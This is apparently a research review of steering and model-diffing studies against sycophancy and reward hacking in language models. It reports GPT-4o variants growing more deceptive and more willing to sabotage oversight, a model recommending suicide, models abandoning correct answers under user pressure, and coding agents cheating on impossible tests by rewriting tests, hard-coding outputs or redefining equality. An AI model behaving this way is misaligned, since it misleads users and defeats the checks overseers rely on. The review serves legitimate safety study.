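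Model diffing on this GPT-4o version found two more relevant features. One activates on conversations where one person deceives another, and the other on descriptions of crimes. Adding either to ordinary GPT-4o made it more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, which shows that these features can contribute to some of the bad behaviour that follows reward hacking. But Wang and colleagues do not report subtracting them from a model that cheats, so the paper doesn't show that an internal edit can stop the cheating itself, nor does it report such a test for sycophancy.

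The paper's closest example to a natural flaw is in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and used internally for evaluations. Before the experiments, 7% of its replies counted as misaligned. About half of these recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem, though nobody had trained the model to do this. Further fine-tuning on harmless human-written data made the problem up to three times as common. The team did not investigate this flaw further, although it was the one that most needed an explanation.

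Wang and colleagues acknowledge how favourable their main case was. They already knew about the bad behaviour, a grader could easily detect it, and they had prompts that reliably brought it out. They were also comparing two models separated by one short round of fine-tuning on a narrow subject, which tends to leave unusually clear traces in the activations. An ordinary post-training run is longer, covers many subjects, and may change the model so much that an SAE trained on the base model no longer describes it well. They expect that other tools might then be necessary, such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features for two models.

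## Steering released chat models away from sycophancy

Outside researchers studying a released chat model have no bad dataset to examine, and they usually have no sycophancy-free version of the model for comparison. So they collect or write examples of sycophancy, compute a direction in the model's activations from them, and use it to steer the model. They work on open-weight models because steering requires access to the activations. The largest model in the studies below has 32 billion parameters and most have 8 billion or fewer, which is far below production scale.

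### Llama 2 and the dispute over fine-tuning

Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition in 2023 and used it to try to change seven behaviours, including sycophancy. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on human feedback. They derived the sycophancy direction from 1,000 multiple-choice questions that Anthropic had published. In each question, users describe themselves and ask for the model's opinion, and one of the two options fits the user's views. For example, a Sikh user asks whether living by Sikh teachings is essential to spiritual fulfilment or only one route among several.

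The team tried every layer on 50 held-out questions. Layer 13 worked best in the smaller model, and layer 14 or 15 usually worked best in the larger one. They added or subtracted the vector at every token after the user's prompt, and kept the strength low because stronger steering made the writing worse.

Individual examples look impressive. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the 7B model with the vector added called this a great idea. With the vector subtracted, it explained that desserts are not a healthy diet.

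The average effects are weaker. In the 13B model, subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the agreeing option from 0.63 to 0.56. Adding the vector should have raised the probability, but it lowered it to 0.60. Sycophancy was the only one of the seven behaviours in this test that did not increase when its vector was added. A system prompt telling the model to think for itself and always be truthful also lowered the probability to 0.60, and combining the prompt with subtraction lowered it to 0.55.

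Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the 13B model's average probability for the correct answer on MMLU questions from 0.63 to 0.58. The paper describes the effect on general knowledge as minimal. But the team had cut each question to two options, so guessing would score about 0.5, and the model lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose by 0.02.

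People argued from the start about whether steering had achieved anything that ordinary training could not. One of the paper's coauthors had predicted that the benefits of steering would add to those of fine-tuning. A critic guessed that Meta had not trained Llama 2 against such obvious sycophancy, and that such training would remove it.

In an early version of the comparison, 8% of the model's free answers counted as sycophantic. Fine-tuning it to choose the non-sycophantic multiple-choice options cut this to 2%, and also subtracting the vector left it at 2%. Critics concluded that fine-tuning had already removed the sycophancy and that steering added nothing measurable. The coauthor replied that steering alone had reached 1%, so either method alone left no room for the other to improve the result. He offered to repeat the experiment on harder questions.

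He also had a theoretical reason to expect the benefits of fine-tuning and steering to add up. Once fine-tuning has made the model almost certain to choose the honest option, the loss is close to zero, so further training on that question barely changes the model. The contrastive vector is computed from the difference between the model's activations after each of the two options, and that difference can still be present when the loss is close to zero.

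The published paper includes results for Llama 2 7B Chat on both kinds of question. GPT-4 scored the free-form answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Treatment | Probability of agreeing option | Free-answer score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Subtract the vector | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tune against sycophancy | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0.42 |

Fine-tuning did much better than steering on multiple-choice questions, and adding steering to it did not help. On free answers, steering halved the sycophancy score, while fine-tuning did not change it. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that steering carries over better from multiple-choice questions to ordinary conversation. However, the free answers started at only 0.58 out of 10, so there was very little sycophancy to remove.

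Critics also objected that training a model to pick A or B is an unnatural way to make its free answers less sycophantic. The team acknowledges that it didn't tune the fine-tuning settings, and one result suggests that they needed tuning. A copy trained to be sycophantic chose the sycophantic option on only 44% of held-out questions, which is worse than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that steering can beat one weak form of fine-tuning on free answers, but not that it beats a serious attempt to remove sycophancy by retraining.

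### Larger chat models

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues used the method to extract a sycophancy direction from each of their models, in a study of which training data contributes to the behaviour.

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, applied this method to two much larger chat models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They computed the direction from about 2,000 questions in the same two Anthropic datasets used in the Llama 2 work, and tested it on 300 questions from a third dataset, in which the user takes a position in philosophy. They used half of the questions to choose the steering strength and the other half for testing, although some test questions had also been used for tuning in another run.

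Before steering, Gemma sided with the user 59.7% of the time and Qwen 84%. Steering lowered these rates by 8.9 and 20.9 percentage points. Ten random vectors of the same size lowered them by 0.5 and 5.3 points on average.

The Qwen result looks less secure when measured by the log-odds of the agreeing option, which can show a change in the model's preference even when its answer stays the same. Steering lowered the log-odds by 1.97, but random vectors lowered them by 1.10 on average, and some by much more. Kelkar and colleagues accept that part of the effect on Qwen may come simply from disturbing the model.

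Random vectors had little effect on Gemma, so its result depends more clearly on the direction of the steering vector. After steering, it sided with the user about 51% of the time, but that rate alone can't show whether it had stopped taking the user's opinion into account. Steering may instead have strengthened Gemma's bias towards whichever option came first, which was already 93% without steering. Every question appeared with its options in both orders, so a model that always chose the first would side with the user exactly 50% of the time.

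The study also steered with vectors for the roles of skeptic, judge and devil's advocate, taken from the library that Lu and colleagues released with *The Assistant Axis*. These vectors were not computed from examples of sycophancy. On average, they lowered the log-odds 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma and 98% as much in Qwen. They were also nearly at right angles to it, with cosine similarities below 0.17. Steering in several quite different directions can therefore make the model side with the user less often on these questions, so researchers don't have to find one particular direction.

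Kelkar and colleagues didn't run general capability tests such as MMLU, and their main results cover only two-option questions. Steering might also reduce agreement of every kind, since *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a similar direction suppressed agreement with true statements too.

### Why a probe can read sycophancy where steering does little

All the steering described so far acted on the residual stream. Each layer writes to this stream through attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* compared steering in all three places in two small chat models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B.

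The study tested a different kind of sycophancy, in which the model drops a correct answer because the user objects. The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, and the user then said something like "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" The researchers trained probes to distinguish replies in which the model gave in from replies in which it kept its answer, then steered the models along the directions of the probes' weights. The table shows how often the models changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the objection.

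| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| System prompt asking for truthfulness | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction in attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe direction in attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe direction in MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction in residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

Steering the attention heads worked best in both models. It halved the sycophancy rate in Llama, although steering them in a random direction also lowered the rate by 9 points. In Gemma the rate fell by only 6 points. Steering the MLP or the residual stream worked no better than a random direction in Llama and had no useful effect in Gemma.

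Gemma's accuracy after the objection rose from 42.6% to 53.6%, more than its sycophancy rate suggests. The study's figures imply that about 5 of those 11 points came from correct answers that the model kept after the objection. The rest came from wrong answers that it corrected when challenged, which is useful but doesn't reduce sycophancy. In Llama, the whole gain came from correct answers that the model kept.

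The effect carried over only partly to other questions. On MMLU, steering the heads lowered the rate from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where the system prompt did equally well. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Gemma's rate hardly changed.

Steering outside the attention heads worked poorly, even though probes there detected sycophancy accurately. In Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was right 99.6% of the time and one on the MLP 97.3%. The poor results are surprising because steering where sycophancy is so easy to detect seems like it should change the behaviour.

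However, steering changes the answer only if later layers use the probe's direction to choose it. Suppose that later layers respond to an activation $h$ according to $u \cdot h$, for some vector $u$. Adding $\alpha w$ to the activation, where $w$ is the probe's direction, changes their response by

$$\alpha\,(u \cdot w).$$

If $w$ is almost at right angles to $u$, the push does almost nothing, however accurate the probe is.

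Training a probe can easily produce a direction that detects sycophancy but has little effect on the answer when subtracted. For example, activations might have two entries that average (2, 2) when the model gives in to the user and (0, 0) when it doesn't. The first entry affects the answer but varies a lot from question to question. The second only registers that the reply contains an apology, and varies a seventh as much. The best probe relies almost entirely on the second entry because it is more reliable, so the probe's direction is about (0.02, 1). Subtracting 2 along that direction removes the apology signal but changes the first entry by only 0.04.

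The difference between the two averages is (2, 2), so subtracting it would change both entries. This may be one reason why contrastive vectors had some effect in the residual stream of other models while probe directions did not. (The studies also measured different behaviours, so the comparison is loose.)

Pushing harder along a poor direction doesn't solve the problem, because it takes the activation far outside its normal range. Steering four of Llama's MLP layers at once lowered the accuracy of its first answers, before any objection, from 51.8% to 41.5%. Steering several MLP layers also produced nonsense such as "Einstein, but Einstein...".

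The apology in this example resembles the study's own sample of a sycophantic reply, which begins by apologising and telling the user they are right. The honest sample begins with "I understand your doubt". If the probes' input included such wording, they could have scored well by detecting that the model had already given in. That would also fit the high accuracy of probes on early layers.

Predicting whether the model will give way is much harder before it starts to reply. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried this with two even smaller models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. The models answered trivia questions and then faced one of four scripted objections, such as a claim of expertise or an emotional appeal. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% of cases, and Llama did so in 43.1%. The researchers looked in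 the residual stream, at the last token before the second reply, for a direction that predicted this change.

The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a case where the model gave way scores higher along the direction than a case where it held firm. Guessing gives 0.5. In a pilot on Qwen, the AUROC was 0.53 when they scored each question with a direction computed only from other questions. Without that separation it had been 0.81, but the pilot had only 52 cases and each activation had 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers per case, a direction can separate almost any two groups, even random ones.

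With more data it reached 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama. Aamir and Bin Adil had set 0.70 in advance as the minimum for trying to intervene, so they never steered these models. The same procedure detected with perfect accuracy whether the prompt contained an objection, so it could find a direction when there was one. Their result doesn't rule out a usable direction in larger models or in the attention heads, but it casts doubt on directions that researchers test only on the examples they used to find them.

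They also found that a common automatic grading method undercounts sycophancy. It marks a reply as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it, so it credits a model that says "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" when the answer is Mars. This method missed 18 to 24 percentage points of sycophancy that a language model detected by judging the final answer.

The attention-head study attributes its better results to where the heads attend. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology, while the 32 with the least accurate probes spread their attention across the whole conversation. Steering the first group may therefore interfere with information about the objection before the residual stream mixes it with other information.

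This explanation is plausible, but the researchers acknowledge that the evidence from attention patterns is only correlational. The comparison also somewhat favours steering heads, because the researchers could steer many heads across several layers at once but steered the residual stream one layer at a time. They also searched over both the number of heads and the steering strength.

### Choosing better examples for the direction

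Choosing the contrasting activations more carefully can also improve steering. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, first worked out which words in the prompt had swayed the model. They tested three chat models (Qwen3-8B and the Instruct versions of Llama 3.0 and 3.1) and the two corresponding Llama base models, all with 8 billion parameters.

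Each prompt contained a four-option MMLU question and an invented expert who endorsed a wrong option. The researchers tested 285 questions with each of the three possible wrong claims and arranged the prompts in six ways. The models followed the wrong claim between 34% and 96% of the time. The rate was highest when two experts agreed, and it was much higher in the Instruct models than in the base models. In four of the five models, the expert's stated answer mattered more relative to the expert's credentials in sycophantic responses than in correct ones.

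The method has four steps:

1. For a prompt that produced a sycophantic answer, estimate how much each token contributed to that answer. The technique, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the answer is to each token as the input changes from a blank baseline to the real prompt.
2. Replace the five most influential tokens with blanks and run the model again.
3. Subtract the second run's activation, at the last token of the prompt, from the first run's. Average this difference over up to 50 prompts to get the steering vector.
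4. Add a multiple of the vector at one late layer while the model answers new prompts, then scale the activation back to its original length.

Steering reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt arrangement. The smallest drop was 6.9 points, in a base model. The largest was in Llama 3.0 8B Instruct, where sycophancy fell from 96.1% to 25.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, it fell from 76.5% to 24.3% with one prompt arrangement. These are the largest reductions in any of the studies covered here.

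However, many of the best results are suspiciously close to 25%, which is what a model would score by guessing among four options. A model that ignored the expert and answered normally should do much better. If it gets a share $p$ of the questions right, each wrong answer will match one of the three wrong claims by coincidence, so its measured sycophancy will be

$$\frac{1-p}{3}.$$

A model that ignored the expert would score about 12% if its accuracy were 65%. To score 24.3%, it would need an accuracy of only 27%.

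Nguyen and colleagues read the common floor as a sign that steering drives the models towards a similar state in which they no longer defer to authority. Steering may instead damage their ability to answer. Three of the thirty results, from two different models, are exactly 24.3%, which is much more likely if the models were giving the same letter every time than if they were considering the questions.

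The paper does not report accuracy after steering, which would show whether sycophancy fell only because steering damaged the answers. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the least sycophancy on a small sample of the same prompts, so the selection did not penalise settings that ruined the answers. The published formula is also puzzling because it adds a vector representing the influence of the most persuasive words, which should make the model defer more. If the vector is large enough to overwhelm the rest of the activation, the model would give similar answers to every question, regardless of the vector's direction.

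Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, improved the examples in a different way, by creating versions with different degrees of sycophancy. They had a model write a neutral reply to each prompt, then rewrite it three times to be increasingly sycophantic. The model then returned to the neutral reply and rewrote it three times to be decreasingly sycophantic, which gave seven versions in total.

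Grading helps because the supposedly neutral replies were already sycophantic. A separate model scored replies at all seven levels on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection of the user's view) to +10 (extreme sycophancy), and the neutral replies averaged 6. An ordinary contrast between neutral and sycophantic replies would therefore compare moderate with extreme sycophancy and cover only a small part of the range.

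The researchers ran the replies through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features at layer 19. They kept the features whose average strength never fell at any step from neutral towards either extreme. This removes features that differ between two sets of replies for unrelated reasons, because those are unlikely to rise steadily through every level. They then steered the model by either setting the chosen features to zero or pushing against them.

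For the steering test, another model checked the replies to 50 prompts for three signs of sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness, and acceptance of the user's framing. The score is the share of these signs present, so lower is better. The best version of the graded method scored 0.33. Persona vectors scored 0.43, and features from ordinary contrastive examples scored 0.45 or 0.47. Two system prompts, which are much simpler to use than steering, scored 0.33 and 0.37.

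The improvement over persona vectors is only about two standard errors, and 0.33 was the best score among ten versions of the method, whose scores ranged up to 0.48. The main comparison also includes no score for the unsteered model, so it doesn't show how much sycophancy any of the methods removed. Bohacek and colleagues present the test mainly as evidence that their features affect the behaviour, and don't claim that steering has to beat a prompt. People can inspect each feature, which is a practical advantage of their method, but the automatic labels need care. For example, the label of one sycophancy feature refers to list markers in German and Russian descriptions of qualities.

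### Long conversations and further training

None of these studies reports whether steering keeps working through a long conversation. The tests in which users object end after one objection, and most of the others consist of a single question. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that single-turn tests can understate how persistent sycophancy is in real use. A user who keeps arguing might therefore overcome steering that was strong enough for the first objection.

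None of them steers a model, trains it further, and then checks whether the same vector still works. The closest evidence comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who computed vectors from the Llama 2 7B base model and used them to steer the chat version, which Meta made by training the base model further. The vectors still had a substantial effect, especially between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that a developer might not have to compute a new vector after every update, although nobody was steering the model while Meta trained it.

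## Whether steering removes sycophancy or agreement in general

Most sycophancy tests count how often a model agrees with users who are wrong, so a model that disagreed with everybody would get a perfect score. Suppose 200 users each state a belief and half of them are right. The table uses invented numbers to compare a model before steering with two possible results of steering it.

| Model | Agrees with 100 users who are wrong | Agrees with 100 users who are right | Correct responses out of 200 |
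|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 60 | 95 | 135 |
| After losing only sycophancy | 10 | 95 | 185 |
| After losing agreement in general | 10 | 45 | 135 |

Both steered versions cut measured sycophancy from 60% to 10%. But the version that lost agreement in general now contradicts 50 more users who are right, so it makes as many mistakes as before. A better measure is the gap

$$P(\text{agree} \mid \text{user right}) - P(\text{agree} \mid \text{user wrong}),$$

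which is 35 points before steering, 85 after losing only sycophancy and 35 again after losing agreement in general. Measuring it requires users who are right, and few steering studies include any.

Yang and colleagues found direct evidence that an ordinary contrastive direction carries plain agreement. When they steered their three models strongly towards sycophancy, the models leaned heavily towards answering "Agree", even on the 100 of 300 test questions where the user disagreed with the statement and "Disagree" was the sycophantic answer. Steering the other way on 20 open-ended prompts lowered sycophancy by 5 to 11 points out of 100, but only the drop in OLMo 3 was more than two standard errors.

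### Testing both sides of a question

Matthew Buchan's *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* tests a model on both sides of each topic. It distinguishes three hypotheses about a direction that lowers agreement:

1. The direction is specific to sycophancy, so steering leaves agreement with true statements alone.
2. The direction produces uniform disagreement, so both kinds of agreement fall equally.
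3. The direction is non-specific but structured: both kinds fall, but by different amounts.

Buchan wrote two contradictory statements on each of 25 topics. Six topics were matters of taste, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets. Seven were matters of opinion, such as remote work, on which training might have given the model a preference. Six were common misconceptions, such as the idea that people use only 10% of their brains, and six were established facts, such as the shape of the Earth. The prompt asked Llama 3 8B Instruct to act as a friend in a casual conversation, give its genuine opinion and say whether it agreed. Buchan sampled 20 answers to each statement.

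Testing both sides of a topic helps distinguish sycophancy from a stable preference. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies but only 16% of the time with the reverse, so it had a fairly stable preference for books. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic only if the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Seven topics qualified, five of them matters of taste, and agreement on them averaged 93%.

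He then computed the average difference between activations before agreeing and disagreeing answers, and steered the model towards disagreement. Agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89%. Agreement with established facts fell by 20%, so the model became less likely to agree that the Earth is round or that vaccines do not cause autism.

The higher starting agreement on the sycophantic topics does not explain their larger drop, because Buchan also reports that agreement with correct facts started at 96% and fell by only 14%. (The 96% average apparently leaves out the statement that humans and dinosaurs did not live at the same time, which the unsteered model affirmed only 55% of the time.) On a subset of the items, a random direction produced a 7-point difference between the two groups, compared with 75 points for the real direction. These results support the third hypothesis.

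Weaker steering also reduced agreement with correct facts. At half strength, the model still agreed 33% of the time on the sycophantic topics, and its agreement with correct facts had already fallen to 78%. At full strength, the figures were 9% and 72%.

The difference between 89% and 14% is weaker evidence of selectivity than it seems, because the sycophantic topics were nearly all matters of taste, while the true statements were facts that the model affirmed consistently. Steering may change weakly held answers more easily than firm ones, and Buchan acknowledges that his measure of sycophancy may partly reflect how shallow the agreement is. A cleaner test would use false claims that the model accepts under pressure. But before steering, the model agreed with the wrong side of the established facts less than 6% of the time, so there was almost no false agreement for steering to remove.

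Removing the casual-friend framing from the prompt worked much better than steering, cutting agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%. When Buchan applied half-strength steering under this neutral prompt, agreement with three correct facts fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a fall of only 3 points under the casual prompt. With 30 answers per condition, the larger drop is nine answers. Still, steering a deployed model affects every conversation, including those where the model was not being sycophantic.

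Buchan could not repeat the test properly on Mistral 7B, because steering lowered its agreement on sycophantic topics only from 96% to 85%.

### Why the direction affects both kinds of agreement

Buchan next checked whether the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently. He took activations from 149 sycophantic agreements and 54 agreements with correct facts, and found the ten directions along which each group varied most. Each set of ten spans a subspace, a flat region of the activation space. The overlap between the subspaces is

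$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i,$$

where $k$ is 10 and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between them. $S$ is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.153 for the two kinds of agreement, whereas random splits of the same activations averaged 0.317.

The steering direction, however, lay about equally in both subspaces, with 31% of its squared length in the sycophantic subspace and 33% in the factual one. Similarly, moving along a diagonal line on a graph changes both coordinates, even though the axes are at right angles. The two kinds of agreement can therefore be distinguished in the model's activations even though this steering vector changes both.

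Some of the lower overlap may come from differences in topic rather than in the kind of agreement. In the real split, one group is mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the other is about vaccines and the Moon landing. In a random split, both halves contain the same topics. Comparing the result with other splits by topic would help to settle this.

The geometry also doesn't explain why steering has an uneven effect, since the direction projects equally onto both subspaces. Buchan suggests two explanations. The difference may develop during the reply, as each token influences the next. Or a few attention heads may carry the distinction, and the residual stream may dilute it by adding their output to everything else. In that case, steering those heads directly should be more selective, but he did not try this.

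*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* provides a partial test. The user objected to the model's first answer, so the objection was justified whenever that answer was wrong. The published accuracy figures imply that steering the heads raised the share of wrong answers the model corrected from about 24% to 39% in Gemma and lowered it from about 25% to 22% in Llama. Steering therefore did not just make the models stick to their first answers. The study did not test users who state a correct belief of their own, so it doesn't show how steering would affect ordinary agreement.

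### The search for a capitulation direction

The null result of Aamir and Bin Adil, who found no direction that usefully predicted when a model would abandon a correct answer, rests on a validation protocol with five parts:

1. Compare conversations about the same question. A model gives way more easily on some questions than others, so a direction computed from all the conversations together might only reflect the subject. The researchers took questions on which the model gave way to some objections but not others, computed the difference within each question, and averaged these differences. This left 48 questions for Qwen and 40 for Llama.
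2. Hold out whole questions. The four conversations about a question share its wording and the model's first answer. A direction computed from three of them has therefore already seen most of the fourth.
3. Shuffle the labels. They randomly reassigned the labels "gave way" and "held firm" within each question and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. This shows what score the method produces when there is nothing to find.
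4. Run a positive control. The same procedure has to find a direction known to exist, and its perfect detection of objections served this purpose.
5. Set the pass mark in advance. Besides reaching an AUROC of 0.70, the direction had to score more than two standard deviations above the shuffled average.

Qwen's best score, 0.582, barely exceeded the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. Llama's 0.548 was below its threshold of 0.581.

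The overfitting became visible as the researchers collected more data. When they scored Qwen's direction on the same conversations they had used to compute it, the AUROC fell from 0.79 with 52 conversations to 0.62 with 355, a drop that would not occur with a strong real signal. In Llama, the same misleading method gave 0.71 even with the full data, above the 0.70 threshold.

Grouping by question also widens the error bars. Qwen replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 44.6% of 276 held-out conversations. Resampling whole questions gives a margin of error of about 8.7 points either way. Treating the conversations as independent would give only 5.9, so the 276 conversations contain about as much information as 125 independent ones.

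This casts doubt on directions tested only on the examples used to find them, especially when the examples are few and the activations are large. It doesn't cast doubt on experiments in which steering changed answers to new questions, as it did for Panickssery and colleagues.

Agreement in general seems easier to predict. In Buchan's 8-billion-parameter model, activations before the reply predicted agreement on held-out topics with an AUROC of 0.81. But a direction could score well on this test by distinguishing true statements from false ones, without containing anything specific to sycophancy.

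### Steering towards a doubting character

A skeptical character might challenge false beliefs without rejecting true ones. The skeptic, judge and devil's advocate vectors that Kelkar and colleagues tested had 68% of CAA's effect on log-odds in Gemma and 98% in Qwen. But in the answers the models chose, the three vectors on average reduced sycophancy about 103% as much as CAA in Gemma and only 62% as much in Qwen. The judge vector had a large effect on Qwen's log-odds but changed the model's sycophancy rate by only 4.4 points.

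Kelkar and colleagues stated in the abstract of their workshop version that persona steering, unlike CAA, maintained accuracy when the user was correct. They tested this only on Qwen, with 16 factual claims, eight true and eight false. A keyword scorer counted 9 of 16 responses as suitable under CAA, 13 under the skeptic persona and 14 under the judge persona. But it counted only 12 for the unsteered model, and it marked one CAA response as hedging even though that response explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4.

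For the later version, an AI reviewer regraded the saved responses. It found the correct fact in all 16 responses from each of the unsteered model, CAA, the skeptic vector and the judge vector. With the devil's advocate vector, 13 responses were correct and three were unclear. The skeptic and judge vectors still did well, but no better than CAA.

The test is also too small to rule out the kind of damage Buchan found. If steering made a model reject 20% of true claims, it would still accept all eight true claims in the test about 17% of the time ($0.8^8 \approx 0.17$). The reviewer checked only whether the correct fact appeared, so it could credit a response that stated the fact but misled the user about whether they were right. The reviewer was also not blinded to which vector had produced each response, and most of the saved responses were cut off at 500 characters.

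It is also unclear whether these vectors work by making the model more sceptical. Steering towards agreeable characters, such as a peacekeeper, did not reliably increase sycophancy. Adding a contrarian vector reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen, subtracting it had that effect. A developer would have to test each vector on each model instead of inferring its effect from its name.

### Separate directions for separate behaviours

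Another response to Buchan's result is to choose examples that separate the behaviours from the start. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) computed one direction for agreeing with users who are wrong, one for agreeing with users who are right, and one for excessive praise. The examples involved arithmetic and simple facts. In one, the user believes that 18 − 12 = 5. The researchers kept only questions that the model reliably answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so that they would not count ignorance as sycophancy.

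In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both throughout.

A simplified activation with two entries can explain this pattern. The first entry is 1 if the model agrees and −1 if it disagrees. The second is 1 if the model's answer is false and −1 if it is true.

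| | Model agrees | Model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| User is wrong | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| User is right | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

Subtracting the average of the other three cells from sycophantic agreement gives a direction along (1, 1). The same subtraction for genuine agreement gives a direction along (1, −1), perpendicular to the first. If an early layer does not yet represent whether the answer is true, the second entry is zero in every cell, so the two directions are identical.

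The example also shows how steering could be selective. Suppose that the model chooses the answer whose entries fit the steered activation better. When the user is wrong, agreeing differs from disagreeing by (2, 2), so subtracting (1, 1) makes agreement less attractive. When the user is right, the difference is (2, −2), and

$$(2, -2)\cdot(1, 1) = 0,$$

so the same edit has no effect. A direction from opinion questions, which have no true answer, would be closer to (1, 0). Subtracting it reduces both kinds of agreement by the same amount. To get a selective direction, researchers therefore need examples in which truth matters, preferably including users who are right.

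In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main steering experiment, the directions were selective. Across the layers of Qwen3-30B, steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour by 17 points on average and the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. But the model was almost never sycophantic on the experiment's easy questions, so the steering added sycophancy instead of removing it.

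The researchers tried to remove sycophantic agreement on TruthfulQA questions in which users suggested an answer. It fell from 49.8% of responses to 45.3%, while genuine agreement barely changed, from 6.2% to 6.0%. This is the only direct test among these studies of a direction built to target sycophantic agreement selectively, and the reduction is small. Genuine agreement was already so rare that it had little room to fall.

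Separating sycophancy about facts from sycophancy about opinions can also help, depending on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares factual sycophancy, where a model corrects a false claim and then gives in, with opinion sycophancy, where it abandons a neutral position to endorse the user's view. The model's internal directions for the two were similar in Gemma 3 12B (cosine similarity 0.84) but not in Llama 3.1 8B (−0.11).

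In Llama, steering with one combined vector lowered factual sycophancy to 11% at best and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Using two vectors with separately chosen strengths lowered these rates to 9% and 7%. The two-vector method gave the researchers more settings to choose from, which may explain part of the improvement. Baez and colleagues did not test agreement with users who were right.

Other results suggest that steering may fix one behaviour but not another. *Beacon* (2025) found that steering reduced emotional validation more than hedged sycophancy, in which a model avoids conflict without agreeing openly. Only 2 of the 11 remaining errors involved emotional validation. In the attention-head study, steering Gemma 3 4B along a direction for truthfulness made its answers more accurate but did little to stop it deferring to users.

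How often a model gives way also depends on the kind of pressure. In Aamir and Bin Adil's paired comparisons, Qwen gave way more often to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, while Llama gave way more often to the emotional appeal. A steering direction computed from one kind of objection may therefore work poorly against another.

### Steering only when it is needed

Conditional steering leaves the direction as it is and applies it only in some conversations:

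$$h' = h - \alpha\, g(h)\, v,$$

where $g(h)$ is 1 if a detector finds that the user's claim is false and 0 otherwise. None of these studies tested this on sycophancy.

The detector would not have to be perfect. Suppose that it catches 90% of false claims and wrongly reacts to 10% of true ones. Applied to the version in the opening table that lost agreement in general, it would leave the model agreeing with 15 users who are wrong and 90 who are right. That makes 175 correct responses out of 200, compared with 135 when steering is always on. (This assumes that the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.)

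Aamir and Bin Adil's null result does not rule out this approach, because the detector only has to recognise a false claim, not predict whether the model will accept it. Pandey's finding that twelve models carry a shared signal for false statements makes such a detector plausible. However, the detector would not help with excessive praise or matters of taste, where no claim is false.

A related method has worked outside the model's activations. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store information about users and then defer to those users' stored beliefs. A classifier decided whether to keep, rewrite or drop each memory for the question at hand. This reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four models and preserved much more accuracy than dropping every memory (44% against 14% in Llama 3.1 8B).

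Steering against sycophancy did not measurably improve on this. After correcting for the number of tests, Sharma and colleagues found no significant reductions and two significant increases in 600 comparisons across the models, defences and strengths. With the classifier in place, mild steering lowered Llama's sycophancy from 35.8% to 31.3%, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They note that they did not test agreement with true statements, so even this reduction might have come from the model disagreeing more in general.

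## Steering trained coding agents away from reward hacking

Steering has worked much better against reward hacking than against sycophancy, although most of the evidence comes from one unusual kind of test. Meek and colleagues used steering to cut cheating in the released model Qwen3.5-27B from 27% of runs to none, without measurably reducing its programming ability. But a page of rules in the prompt cut cheating to 2%, so it is unclear how much steering adds.

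### Tasks that only cheating can pass

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), a benchmark made by having a language model alter the tests of ordinary programming problems until they contradicted the written specification. Meek and colleagues used the "conflicting" version, where two tests require different answers to the same call, such as $f(2) = 4$ and $f(2) = 5$. No legitimate solution can pass both, so any pass counts as cheating.

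Zhong and colleagues found four ways models pass the tests anyway. The models rewrite the tests, write code that checks for a test's input and returns the expected output, redefine "equals" so that every comparison succeeds, or count the calls to a function so that it returns a different answer the second time.

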